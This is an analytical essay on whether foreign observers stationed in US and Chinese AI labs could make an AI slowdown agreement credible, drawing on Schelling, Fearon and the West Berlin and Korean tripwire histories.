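# Tripwire Forces, Hostages and Foreign Observers in AI Labs

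## How foreign presence can make a promise credible

A tripwire force is a group of troops too small to stop an attack, which a government stations where an attack would kill some of them and so draw their home country into the conflict. A hostage is a person or asset that one party puts under another's control and loses if it breaks its promise. Rulers in antiquity exchanged hostages to secure treaties. Since the Second World War, the United States has kept small garrisons in exposed places, largely because an attack on them would draw it into the conflict. In both practices, the presence of people on foreign soil supports a promise that others might not otherwise believe.

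Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same difficulty. If the United States and China agreed to slow the development of the most capable AI systems, each would want some assurance about the other's laboratories. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read the companies' records. The paper's case rests on what the inspectors would see. How their presence would affect the host's incentives is a separate question. If Chinese engineers worked every day in an American lab, or Americans in a Chinese one, breaking the agreement might have worse consequences for the host, as attacking a garrison does for an invader. Or the state with the best AI might be able to send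 the foreigners home or ignore them.

We have to infer how foreign presence in AI labs could make a promise credible by looking at garrisons, hostages and inspectors elsewhere. In this comparison, the host state is the one where the foreigners are, and the sending state is the one they come from. A resident observer is a foreign national whom another state or an international body stations inside a lab for the long term. A host defects when it breaks the agreement to gain an advantage, whether openly or in secret.

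### Why promises between states are hard to believe

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) worked out much of the reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He argued that two parties need a promise whenever their agreement leaves either of them an incentive to cheat. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise silence. Both want the promise to work, but it fails because they know the prisoner would have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him, which makes the promise believable because the kidnapper could punish him for breaking it. Similarly, a corporation's right to be sued looks like a burden when someone sues, but without it the corporation could not borrow money or sign a contract.

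Enforcing a promise requires an authority that can punish violations and a way to detect them, and states can count on neither. No court can jail a great power, so the injured party can rely only on penalties it can impose itself, and it may never discover the cheating. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes the result as a commitment problem: both sides would prefer some bargain to a fight, but they cannot reach it because at least one of them would have an incentive to renege. He illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings give people a reason to keep many bargains, but they do not help here, because the one who trusts wrongly may not survive to retaliate.

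Fearon also considers a state that expects to grow stronger. It can sincerely offer moderate terms today, but it cannot commit to not using its greater bargaining power later. A declining rival may then choose to fight early, more because it fears the peace it would later have to accept than because it expects an attack. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to AI. It describes the risk of pre-emptive war as significant and attributes it more to commitment problems than to states' secrecy about their own strength.

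The leading state has a stake in the problem too. Schelling remarked that a nation close to acquiring an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it, if it can find a way, because a frightened enemy might otherwise strike while it still can. Such a nation would need a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others believe because breaking it would hurt the promiser more than keeping it. A leading AI state might therefore accept foreigners in its labs out of self-interest, provided that their presence made breaking its promise more harmful to itself.

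### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways that leaders can make their word credible, tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie hands by creating costs that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. His main example is audience costs, the political damage that a leader suffers at home for backing down. Leaders sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilizing troops, that they cannot get back whatever happens next. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, matches tying hands with commitment and sinking costs with signaling. Tying hands changes what a state will later want to do, while sinking costs only gives others information about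 what it already wanted.

The distinction matters for observers because an observer program could be expensive, intrusive and sincere, and still do nothing to prevent a breach two years later. Suppose the American government vets several dozen Chinese engineers, builds secure offices for them and lets them learn trade secrets that American companies would rather have kept. Beijing may well conclude that Washington is serious. But if Washington is later tempted to defect, the money and the secrets are gone whether or not it does, so a calculating government will ignore them. Only consequences that it would avoid by keeping its promise can deter it.

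Most real arrangements mix several kinds of cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts them by whether the state bears them now or later and whether they depend on what it does. This adds two types to Fearon's. Installment costs are fixed future costs, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. Reducible costs are borne immediately, but the state can offset them by keeping its word, as a tenant recovers a deposit. In Quek's experiments, all four types made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. Hosting observers is largely an installment cost, which the host could end by closing the program. Quek notes that installments a state can stop create their own commitment problem and may need tied hands to support them.

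Mobilizing an army costs money regardless of the outcome, but it also ties a state's hands, because it makes victory more likely if war comes (Slantchev 2005, *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*). A few dozen engineers sent as observers add nothing to the sending state's fighting strength, so their presence can tie anyone's hands only through politics, if at all.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that states tie their hands at all. He argues that leaders keep their commitments flexible because they dread being dragged into the wrong war, and that Schelling's picture of the Cold War was mistaken. If Reiter is right, both parties to a lab agreement would look for loopholes. The host would want a clause that let it remove observers in an emergency, and the sending state would want to decide for itself how strongly to object to their removal. But his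 argument concerns commitments to fight, and it depends on how terrible the wrong war would be. A commitment to answer a breach with trade restrictions is less frightening, so governments might be more willing to bind themselves to it, but it would also deter the host less.

### Tripwires, hostages and human shields

Foreigners at a site can affect behavior through three mechanisms, which writers on deterrence often conflate. The mechanisms differ in who suffers the loss and who punishes.

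With a tripwire, harm to the foreigners brings a response from their home state. Schelling wrote that committing a token force that could not escape increases the commitment to full resistance. He borrowed the columnist Walter Lippmann's comparison of such a force to a jewelry store's plate glass window, which anyone can break, but not without an uproar. A tripwire binds the sending state because doing nothing after its people had died would be shameful or politically ruinous. In *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Slack (2018) attributes the effect to nationalism, which he believes all states share and any attacker can therefore understand.

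Slack attaches two conditions that carry over to AI. The first is that the sending state must be able to escalate, which in his military cases means bringing up more forces once fighting has begun. A country whose observers were mistreated in a foreign lab would need an equivalent. Choussat and Khoja mention export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks as ways to slow a rival that revoked access. The second condition is that the adversary must actually trip the wire. Slack finds that motivated attackers still pursue their aims by means that stay below the threshold of conventional war. Staying below the threshold would be easy for a lab. An army cannot overrun a garrison without killing soldiers, but a company could start a forbidden training run in another building without alerting or harming its resident observers.

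A promiser that gives a hostage loses something it values if it breaks its promise, without any outraged third party having to act. Reiter writes that during the Peloponnesian Wars, when oaths no longer seemed enough, the Greek belligerents exchanged hostages to back peace agreements, on the understanding that if one side broke the agreement, the other would kill the hostages it held. Forking Paths' *The Hannibal Directive and the Dark Politics of Hostages* gives an older example from China's Eastern Zhou period (771–256 BC), when states exchanged "hostage sons", usually princes.

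A hostage works only if the holder believes that the giver cares about the hostage. Schelling imagined a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court but cannot dispel the enemy's suspicion that he dislikes her. To avoid this doubt, he suggested, half seriously, that every American five-year-old attend kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. He could not imagine the United States starting a nuclear war while its children were there, though he admitted that the Russians might not be quite sure of that. Hostages can also stay at home. Two countries that agree to leave their populations undefended put them at each other's mercy as surely as if they had sent them abroad. Objects can serve as hostages too. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the "Plan A" scenario for a deal between the United States and China includes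 kill switches through which each country could destroy the other's new AI chips if the deal broke down.

A human shield is a person whose presence at a site is meant to deter others from attacking it. Foreigners make especially good shields against their own government. If Beijing were thinking of bombing an American data center to stop a dangerous project, the Chinese citizens working inside would be a reason to hold back. Their presence would protect the host even if it had just broken its promise, so shielding makes defection safer, which is the opposite of a tripwire's effect. But shielding doesn't always work. Beijing could call its people home first, or use malicious code to ruin a training run without hurting anybody in the building.

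### Who holds whom

Schelling called the American divisions in Europe hostages, and added that the soldiers' wives and children had perhaps been a more persuasive "trip wire" than the troops. The word "hostages" makes sense for Europe because the United States was promising to fight if the Soviet Union attacked, and the people it had put in danger were its own.

A classical hostage belongs to the party that might break its word, and the other side holds it. An observer in the leading state's lab is in the opposite position. A Chinese engineer in California, for example, belongs to the state that is relying on the promise and lives within reach of the state that might break it. If the United States defected and then treated him badly, the direct loss would be China's. Beijing might even soften its response to a breach while its citizens were still on American soil. So a one-way posting puts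 none of the host's own people at risk, and may give the host a hostage.

| Arrangement | Whose people are exposed | Who can harm them | Whom the arrangement should restrain | What that party risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage given for a treaty | The promiser's | The other party | The promiser | Its own people or property |
| Allied garrison in West Berlin | The protecting states' | The Soviet Union | The Soviet Union | War with the protecting states |
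| Observers sent one way into the leading state's labs | The sending state's | The host state | The host state | Whatever response the sending state chooses |
| Observers exchanged between both states' labs | Each state's | The other state | Both states | Its own people abroad, its view into the rival's labs, and the rival's response |

Only reciprocal presence resembles an exchange of hostages. If Americans worked in Chinese labs while Chinese observers worked in American ones, the United States would put its own citizens at risk by defecting. Schelling suggested larger versions of the idea for nations desperate to avoid mutual destruction, such as exchanging large populations or moving both governments to one island, where their agencies would occupy alternate city blocks.

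Exchanged inspectors still only loosely resemble hostages. Nobody expects a modern government to execute inspectors because a treaty has failed, and few people would volunteer for an exchange that depended on such a threat. The American in Shenzhen would more probably lose a visa. The United States would then be less able to see what Chinese labs were doing, which would matter much more if Washington feared those labs than if it believed its own were well ahead. The king's-daughter problem also returns, because each government would have to guess how much the other cared about a few dozen technical staff.

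The Berlin comparison also breaks down because the Allied garrison was guarding its hosts against someone else. Schelling thought the garrison held back the Soviet army, and whether or not he was right, West Berliners had good reason to want the troops to stay. In an AI lab, the host is the party that might break the promise. It also controls the building, issues the visas, programs the door badges and decides who may attend which meeting, so it could shut observers out without having to get past them as an invader would a garrison.

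### When a host would defect

A simple condition brings these considerations together. Let G be what the host gains by defecting, R the cost to the host of the sending state's response, q the probability that the response comes, and H whatever the host forfeits directly, whether or not anyone responds. Take the value of keeping the agreement as zero. Defecting then yields G, minus an expected penalty of q times R, minus H, and a host that weighs gains and losses evenly will defect if

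**G > qR + H**

The host compares the costs it expects, so q is its own estimate. Even a firm intention to respond would gain the sending state nothing if the host did not believe it. The condition excludes money already spent on the observer program, because the host cannot recover it by behaving well. Observers matter only if they change q or H. A tripwire would work by raising q and a hostage by raising H, whereas a human shield would lower q.

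Suppose that G is 100, R is 200 and H is zero. With no observers, the host puts the chance of a response at 0.3, so the expected penalty is 60 and it defects. Observers raise the chance to 0.4, because their mistreatment would cause anger at home. The expected penalty rises by a third, to 80, but the host still defects. If the observers had raised the chance to 0.55, the expected penalty would have been 110 and the host would have kept its word. The host keeps its word only if q, the chance of a response, exceeds (G − H)/R, which here is 0.5. A foreign presence therefore deters defection only if it raises q from below this threshold to above it, and evidence that it makes a response somewhat more likely is not enough to show that it deters.

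A hostage could make up the difference. With q at 0.4, the expected penalty is 20 less than the gain, so the host would be deterred if it automatically forfeited something worth more than 20. With q at 0.3, the forfeit would have to be worth more than 40. The size of the response also matters. If R were 90 and H zero, even a certain response would not deter the host, which is another form of Slack's point about the capacity to escalate. The example holds all these quantities fixed, although G and R would probably change as AI systems improved.

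The probability q also combines two steps, since the sending state has to detect a breach and then decide to respond. Suppose it detects half of all breaches and responds to 60 percent of those, which gives the original 0.3. Anger over the treatment of observers affects the decision to respond. If it raised the response rate to 80 percent, q would reach 0.4. Even a certain response would raise q only to 0.5, where the host is indifferent between complying and defecting. Better detection does more in this case. If observers raised the detection rate to 92 percent without causing more anger, q would be about 0.55 and the host would comply. But if fear for the observers' safety also cut the response rate to 40 percent, q would fall to about 0.37 and the host would defect again.

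A host can also break an agreement in steps, each too small to provoke a response, which strategists call salami tactics. Schelling observed that acting in increments denies the other side the dramatic act that would trigger retaliation. Suppose the host splits its gain of 100 into ten steps worth 10 each, and each step carries a 4 percent chance of the full penalty of 200. The expected penalty per step is 8, less than the gain, so the host benefits from taking every step. Over all ten steps, the chance of a response is only about 34 percent, well below the 50 percent that would have deterred a single open breach. Schelling's remedy was to match small violations with small penalties, which a government is more willing to carry out. For a lab, the sending state would need observers able to notice a modest excess in computing use, and a penalty small enough that the state would actually impose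 it.

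## The Allied garrison in West Berlin

After the Second World War, the victors divided Berlin into sectors, although the city lay about a hundred miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany. That zone became East Germany, and the American, British and French sectors became West Berlin, which was surrounded by Communist territory. By the early 1960s the three Western powers kept about 12,000 troops there, some 7,000 of them American, and the Soviet forces nearby were far larger. General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, considered the city indefensible (Trauschweizer, *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie*, 2006). The Soviet Union never attacked it, and West Berlin became the standard example of a tripwire that worked.

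### How a small garrison could deter a large army

Schelling makes the best-known case for the garrison in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He begins by arguing that nobody doubts Americans would fight for California, but that a promise to fight abroad, for a city inside East Germany, needs support.

Schelling adds that if both sides fear a war, the advantage often goes to the side that can leave the other with the last chance to avoid it. He tells a story in which someone reminds the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that Berlin is not worth a war to him either. Khrushchev replies that the Western powers are the ones who would have to cross a frontier. Stationing troops in West Berlin reversed those positions, because Soviet soldiers would then have to cross the line and kill Americans to take it.

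Schelling described what 7,000 Americans could do against the Red Army: "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it impossible for the United States to back down without embarrassment. He pointed out that the American government had used similar reasoning when it asked Congress to let it station divisions in Europe in peacetime. The government argued that the divisions would leave Moscow in no doubt that the United States would be involved from the start, not that they could defeat a superior Soviet army.

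West Berlin suited this purpose because it was small and had a sharp boundary, so the Western powers could not easily overlook an intrusion. But their response was left vague. Schelling supposed that the United States was committed to holding the western sectors, then to restoring the boundary if it lost ground, and perhaps to reconquering the city. At some point, the fighting might get out of control. The threat could therefore deter Soviet leaders even if they doubted that an American president would calmly choose to fight a nuclear war over Berlin, as long as they believed an attack might start something that nobody could stop.

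George and Smoke (1974), in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, describe a more modest role for the garrison. They write that it was meant to be just large enough that the Soviets would need large-scale, unmistakable military action to take the city quickly. To deter such action, Washington relied on emphatic public commitments, backed by NATO and the American nuclear arsenal. On this account, the soldiers would have been useful even if their deaths enraged nobody, because they ruled out a quiet takeover.

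Schelling wrote that the troops represented the "pride, the honor, and the reputation" of the American government and its armed forces. Reputation differs from pride and honor because it concerns what others will expect next time. Schelling thought the United States had to react in Berlin because Moscow would otherwise stop believing its threats elsewhere. Even a cold-blooded president could accept that argument, and it does not depend on American deaths. Washington worried about its reputation over Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast, although the troops holding it were Chinese Nationalists.

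Honor concerns what a government owes its soldiers and its flag, regardless of what foreigners think. Revenge is the wish to punish whoever killed the soldiers. Schelling does not mention revenge in his passage, though the heroic and dramatic deaths he imagined might well provoke it. Revenge also depends on how the public reacts, which later researchers have tested with surveys. If a host state expelled foreign observers from an AI lab unharmed, few people would want revenge, and the state that sent them would mainly be defending its reputation.

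### What Moscow and East Berlin did instead

In 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. According to George and Smoke, the aim was to force the Western powers to choose between staying in the city and creating an independent West German state. Soviet troops did not have to attack anyone. As Schelling observed, a blockade does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, and there is no single moment when the other side must respond. He compared it to a landlord turning off a tenant's water and electricity instead of evicting him.

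The garrison was little help against the blockade, since it needed supplies too. To reopen the roads, Western troops would have had to push past Soviet ones and perhaps fire first. General Lucius Clay, then the American military governor, at first called for a military response but soon turned to supplying the city by air. The airlift left the Soviets to decide whether to use force, because they could stop it only by attacking aircraft. They had not expected the United States to be capable of such an operation, and they lifted the blockade in the spring of 1949.

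Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, uses the blockade as a case of advancing without attacking. In his theory, a challenger exploits gray areas in the limits its opponent has set, taking as much as it can without openly firing on the other side. He found that two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, such as an awkwardly placed island or an ambiguous border. West Berlin's boundary was clear enough, but there were gray areas in the roads, the air corridors and the Western powers' rights in the eastern half of the city.

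By the fall of 1958, some 10,000 East Germans were arriving in West Berlin every month. On November 27, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to negotiate turning the city into a demilitarized "free city". If they did not, he said, he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the access routes to the city.

In *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*, Selvage translated the minutes of a meeting held 17 days before the ultimatum. At that meeting, Khrushchev explained his plan to the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka. Moscow would stop carrying out its duties in Berlin, and the East German premier would ask the British and Americans to leave. Western governments would then have to deal with East Germany over transport. Khrushchev expected tension and some kind of economic blockade from the West, but assured the Poles that "War will not result from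 it."

Khrushchev never handed over the routes, but the threat alone brought the Western powers to a conference in Geneva in 1959. East German observers attended, which Khrushchev counted as de facto recognition of their state. George and Smoke conclude that the Soviets "designed around" American deterrence. They avoided a blockade, and the West still offered them significant concessions in Berlin at one point.

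The refugees kept leaving, and on August 13, 1961, East German police and construction workers closed the border between the two halves of the city and began to build the Berlin Wall. They did so mainly to stop the exodus, though Maddrell's *The Western Secret Services, the East German Ministry of State Security* finds that the authorities also had security reasons. The Kennedy administration had mostly expected interference with Western access to West Berlin, and NATO had plans for that. The Wall instead confined East Germans, and its builders could put it up without touching an Allied soldier. Kennedy reportedly said that a wall was "a hell of a lot better than a war".

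Schelling's explanation is that the West had an inescapable commitment to its own sectors but only a vague one to the city as a whole. The Soviets probably guessed that the West would interpret the vague one leniently. He thought the Wall might never have gone up if the Western powers had somehow obliged themselves to knock it down.

Kennedy sent another 1,500 soldiers to Berlin over the objections of his senior generals. Hundreds of thousands of West Berliners cheered their arrival. But the larger garrison was no better able to stop East Germany from building the Wall.

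### Salami tactics around a tripwire

Schelling explained salami tactics with the example of a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Governments that use these tactics also leave themselves a way to deny responsibility. For example, they stop a convoy, then blame an official for acting without orders if the other side resists, or treat the stop as a precedent if it doesn't.

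The tactic works because every commitment has a threshold below which nobody will act on it, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. The garrison made it unusually clear that armed entry into the western sectors would set off the tripwire, so Soviet leaders could infer that most other moves were safer. Resident observers in a lab would have a similar effect. A host would openly break the agreement by expelling them, but might not by delaying their access to records for a few weeks.

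The Americans tried to protect some of the gray areas. Steinstücken, a village of 190 people, belonged to the American sector but lay entirely within East German territory, and East German guards restricted access to it after August 13. Clay, who had returned to Berlin as Kennedy's special representative, flew there by helicopter on September 21. The next day he brought in military policemen, three of whom stayed. Their presence in effect extended the tripwire to a place where the American commitment had been doubtful. Trauschweizer reports that Norstad thought probes like Clay's carried a very high risk of war.

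Schelling also suggested that a country cultivate a reputation for occasionally reacting when it did not need to, so that opponents would be less sure which small violations were safe. Clay took a similar approach in Berlin. According to his aide, Clay believed he had to make the crisis dangerous enough that Moscow would restrain the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht.

On October 22, 1961, East German border police stopped the American diplomat Allan Lightner and his wife on their way to the opera in East Berlin and asked for their papers. American officials had crossed without showing papers since 1945. The United States did not recognize East Germany, so it regarded showing papers to East German guards as a political concession. Armed American soldiers walked Lightner through the crossing, Checkpoint Charlie. On October 25, after more refusals, ten American tanks moved up to the crossing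 and jeeps escorted officials across.

On October 27, according to Prologue Magazine, ten Soviet tanks faced the American tanks from about 100 yards away. The National Security Archive attributes the Soviet deployment to a mistaken belief that the Americans meant to break through the Wall. Clay had built a replica of the Wall so that his soldiers could practice tearing it down, and Soviet intelligence had found out. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, negotiated secretly with a KGB officer in Washington, and the tanks withdrew on October 28, the Soviet ones first.

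Clay had shown that Moscow, not Ulbricht, controlled the border, but he did not restore the old arrangement. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had already rejected Clay's proposal for a raid into East Berlin on the grounds that access there was not a vital interest. The United States then settled for making Soviet officials show their papers too. In February 1962 the Soviets announced temporary closures of the air corridors to West Berlin for military exercises, and Western aircraft ended up flying only above 10,000 feet. The garrison remained in place throughout both disputes, but Clay considered the flight restriction another needless surrender of Allied rights.

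### Whether the garrison prevented an invasion

If nobody would have attacked West Berlin anyway, the absence of an attack does not show that the garrison deterred one. Poast and Reiter (2021) argue in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* that this was the case. They cite declassified records indicating that Moscow did not want to invade West Berlin, even in the crisis years of 1948–49 and 1958–61. By their account, Soviet and East German leaders discussed refugees, the East German economy, diplomatic recognition and closing off access, but did not discuss an invasion, even as a contingency.

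Other documents are consistent with this. The minutes of a June 1959 meeting, published alongside Selvage's translation, record Khrushchev telling Ulbricht that it was not worth pushing the West "to the wall". A review in sehepunkte (2004) of documents edited by Uhl and Wagner dates specific East German plans to October 1960, but these were for closing the border, and Soviet leaders opposed any change there until the summer of 1961. Harrison recounts in an op-ed for *Die Welt am Sonntag* that in late September 1961, after the Wall went up, Khrushchev told Ulbricht to avoid steps that could make things worse.

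This evidence weakens Schelling's claim that 12,000 men were holding back the Red Army, but it does not refute it, because a frightening enough deterrent may keep an option from being considered at all. Officials rarely write memos about ideas they all regard as suicidal. George and Smoke, who wrote before the archives opened, believed that the Soviets badly wanted the West out of Berlin and avoided overt force because they took American deterrence seriously. The 1958 minutes give this some support. A Polish official at the meeting endorsed Khrushchev's plan on the condition that it would not cause a war, so fear of war was at least limiting what the Soviets' allies would accept.

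The lack of an invasion plan in the archives is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Moscow never wanted to invade. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the records would contain no plan if Moscow never wanted to invade, and a 60 percent chance if it wanted to but was thoroughly deterred. Someone who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should then give the first a 60 percent probability. These figures are invented, but the conclusion would not change much unless deterred governments usually left invasion plans in their files.

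The garrison may not have been what deterred Moscow, if anything did. The blog romeosquared.eu (2021), replying to Poast and Reiter, points out that successful deterrence is always a counterfactual and that nuclear weapons surely backed the 7,000 Americans. Kennedy's instructions of October 20, 1961, for responding to a blockade of Berlin support this. They began with a platoon-sized probe and proceeded through an economic embargo and naval harassment to attacks on East Germany by divisions. If the Soviets still did not back down, Kennedy would authorize selective use of nuclear weapons, which he acknowledged might lead to general nuclear war.

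With a penalty that large, a tripwire only has to raise the chance of a response slightly. If the penalty in the earlier example were 10,000 instead of 200, deterring the host would require a 1 percent chance of a response instead of 50 percent. A garrison that raised the chance of war by two percentage points might have been decisive in Berlin, but observers who raised the chance of export controls by the same amount would almost never change a host's decision.

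Altman still thinks tripwires are often the best tool against sudden seizures of territory. In his 2018 slides for the research company NSI, he cites West Berlin as a precedent but also warns that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation. To separate the effect of the troops from the effect of everything that backed them, researchers would need a case in which a garrison changed size while other conditions stayed similar. Poast and Reiter believe Korea in 1949 and 1950 comes close.

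### Why Moscow could not send the troops home

Khrushchev wanted the garrison out, but the Western powers held their sectors of Berlin by right of occupation, as victors in the war. Neither the Soviet Union nor East Germany had invited them, so there was no invitation to withdraw. Khrushchev told Gomułka that Moscow would unilaterally stop observing the agreement on Berlin's status, on the grounds that West Germany had violated the postwar settlement by joining NATO. But this would have ended only Moscow's participation in the agreement, and the Americans could still have refused if the East German premier had asked them to leave.

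Ulbricht complained in June 1959 that the Western powers should no longer be able to invoke occupation rights 14 years after the war, but they continued to do so. The Soviets proposed a package that would have let a symbolic force stay for a time, and the West rejected most of it. Kennedy declared at the United Nations in September 1961 that the Allied presence in West Berlin was not negotiable.

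The Western powers had a weaker claim to travel to and within Berlin than to keep troops there. Trauschweizer notes that some of the procedures Clay was defending rested on routine rather than on any clearly expressed agreement. That made the checkpoints and air corridors better targets for Soviet pressure than the barracks.

The soldiers were also armed and took orders only from their own side. General Albert Watson, the American commandant in Berlin, answered to the army's European headquarters in Heidelberg, which was under Norstad and the president. This could make the Americans slow. Three commands had to confer before helicopters could remove seven East German refugees from Steinstücken, and the commander in Heidelberg furiously told Clay to stop interfering with his troops. But no Soviet or East German official had a place in the chain of command. To remove the garrison against Washington's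 will, the Soviets would have had to starve it out or fight it, and the airlift had already shown that starving it out would be hard.

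## American troops in South Korea

In 1949 the United States withdrew thousands of soldiers from South Korea and left a small group of advisers. North Korea invaded the following year. Soviet documents record what Stalin asked about the American troops before and after they left. Poast and Reiter base much of their case against tripwire forces on comparing these questions.

### What Stalin asked in 1949 and 1950

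Korea had been a Japanese colony until 1945. By 1948 it had split into a communist North under Kim Il Sung and a non-communist South under Syngman Rhee, each of whom hoped to take over the other half. Kim could not attack without Soviet help, and in March 1949 he asked Stalin for it. Stalin did not object in principle, but first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim told him up to 20,000, and estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin replied that the Americans would "interfere in case of hostilities", and declined to support an attack.

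According to *What's in a Tripwire* (Work, 2022), most officials in Washington regarded South Korea as a strategic liability, and the last American combat troops left in June 1949. When Moscow asked in September how many Americans remained, the North Koreans estimated between 500 and 2,400. They expected American instructors to help organize the South's defense as soon as fighting began. American officials privately called the remaining Americans a "trip-wire."

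Kim tried again in January 1950, promising to capture Seoul within days. Stalin began to relent later that month, provided the plan was not too risky, and approved it in April. He insisted on speed, because "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses." North Korea attacked on June 25.

Poast and Reiter conclude that the larger force helped deter an invasion and the smaller one did not. But other things besides the American withdrawal changed between the two conversations. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists took power in China that October. Stalin also came to see political advantages in a Korean war, which might help him keep China from competing for leadership of the communist world. Poast and Reiter concede that their evidence does not prove the withdrawal was necessary and sufficient for the invasion.

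Korea is also an easy case for critics of tripwires. Washington had sent the advisers to train an army, and no president had promised to fight if they were harmed. Work notes that only uncertain signals of American commitment backed them. Their failure to deter Stalin is weaker evidence about a garrison with stronger backing, like the one in West Berlin.

### The fait accompli

Stalin and Kim were planning a fait accompli, a gain seized so quickly that the other side must accept it or suffer heavy losses to reverse it. Kim expected South Koreans to rise up in support of the invasion. He told Stalin that the whole population would be backing the new government by the time American reinforcements arrived. The Americans would then have had to land on a hostile coast and reconquer a country, which is much harder than helping an ally that is still fighting.

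Most accounts assume an aggressor attempts a fait accompli because it expects the defender to accept a small loss. Poast and Reiter add that conquest can itself strengthen the aggressor by giving it mountains, islands or industry that make a counterattack harder. The defender may then decide it is too late to counterattack, even if it is angry and worried about its reputation.

The condition for defection shows why delay matters. Suppose the chance of a response is 60 percent while the fighting continues and 20 percent once it is over. An aggressor that is 80 percent sure of finishing before the defender decides faces a 28 percent chance of a response overall. If a larger garrison cuts its chance of finishing in time to 20 percent, the chance of a response rises to 52 percent, just above the 50 percent needed for deterrence in the earlier example. The chance rises because the defender has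 more time to decide before the war is lost, even though it is no more willing to fight.

A forbidden training run could also be a fait accompli if the host finished it before the other state could respond. Observers with no power to halt the work could not slow it down as 20,000 soldiers might slow an army, but they could give their government more time to respond by reporting the run early.

### Why the United States fought anyway

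The small force failed to deter the invasion, but the United States responded as Stalin had feared. President Harry Truman ordered air and naval support for South Korea on June 27 and committed ground troops on June 30. The war lasted three years and killed more than 36,000 Americans.

American casualties had little to do with Truman's decision to intervene in Korea. Few if any Americans had died when he first ordered forces into action. Truman compared the invasion to the aggression of the 1930s, which the democracies had failed to stop, and his advisers worried about Japan and about the reputation of the United States. These reasons would have applied even if there had been no American military advisers in South Korea.

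Stalin soon heard of American losses, including bombers shot down over Korea. Poast and Reiter point out that he responded by urging North Korea to finish the war before more Americans could arrive. An aggressor that has already attacked may treat the first deaths as a reason to hurry.

The United States was therefore more willing to fight than Stalin had expected, or at least quicker to do so. But only his own estimate of its willingness could deter him. Officials in Washington could hardly have corrected that estimate, since many of them had not expected to fight for South Korea either. Work writes that, before the war, they had assumed they could keep a political commitment to the country without a military one.

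### Acheson's speech

An older explanation for the invasion is that Stalin doubted American resolve. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, described an American defense perimeter running from the Aleutian Islands through Japan to the Ryukyus. South Korea was outside that line, and Stalin began to favor Kim's plan later that month.

But Acheson also said that the United Nations would resist aggression elsewhere in the Pacific, and press coverage at the time implied that South Korea was inside the perimeter. In internal discussions, Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed the speech as "slander" and a "smokescreen", so they apparently did not take it as a sincere statement of American plans. The historian Kim Donggil concludes from these documents that the speech was not the deciding factor. Stalin's later behavior also suggests this, since he would have had less need for secrecy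 and speed if he had believed that the United States had decided not to defend South Korea.

Even if the speech was unimportant, Stalin could have doubted American resolve for other reasons, including the withdrawal itself. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) calls Korea perhaps the most famous example of a challenger exploiting such doubts, and argues that American reluctance to show an interest in South Korea contributed to the decision to invade. Bringing the troops home made South Korea easier to conquer and also suggested that Washington did not much care about it. Because the withdrawal had both effects at once, we cannot tell how much each mattered by comparing 1949 with 1950. Stalin may have thought that the Americans cared enough to help an ally that was holding out, but not enough to retake one that had fallen.

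### Troops on the invasion route

The United States kept a much larger force in South Korea after the armistice of 1953, with about 75,000 troops by 1956 and between 50,000 and 70,000 for the next fifteen years. One division held 18.5 miles of the front along the Demilitarized Zone, the strip separating the two Koreas, and another waited between the zone and Seoul. Together they blocked two main corridors that armies had used during the war.

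Work calls these troops a tripwire, but the two divisions could also fight, and the South Korean army alongside them was growing stronger. North Korea has not invaded again, but we would expect that whether the troops' vulnerability or their strength deterred it.

North Korea did kill Americans in smaller attacks. In 1969 it shot down an American EC-121 spy plane, killing all 31 people aboard, and the United States did not retaliate with force. On August 18, 1976, North Korean soldiers attacked a party trimming a poplar tree at Panmunjom, inside the Demilitarized Zone, and killed two American officers, Captain Arthur Bonifas and Lieutenant Mark Barrett. President Gerald Ford's administration considered military retaliation but instead sent American and South Korean soldiers to cut down the tree three days later, while bombers flew nearby and other forces stood ready. Kim Il Sung sent a message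 of regret, and the crisis ended.

Although the killings at Panmunjom do not show that the United States would have stood aside during an invasion, they do show that a government can lose soldiers to a hostile army and still choose a small response. Poast and Reiter give other examples. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983, the United States eventually withdrew from Lebanon. In each case leaders could weigh the dangers of a wider war and decide how to respond to the deaths.

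### The move south of Seoul

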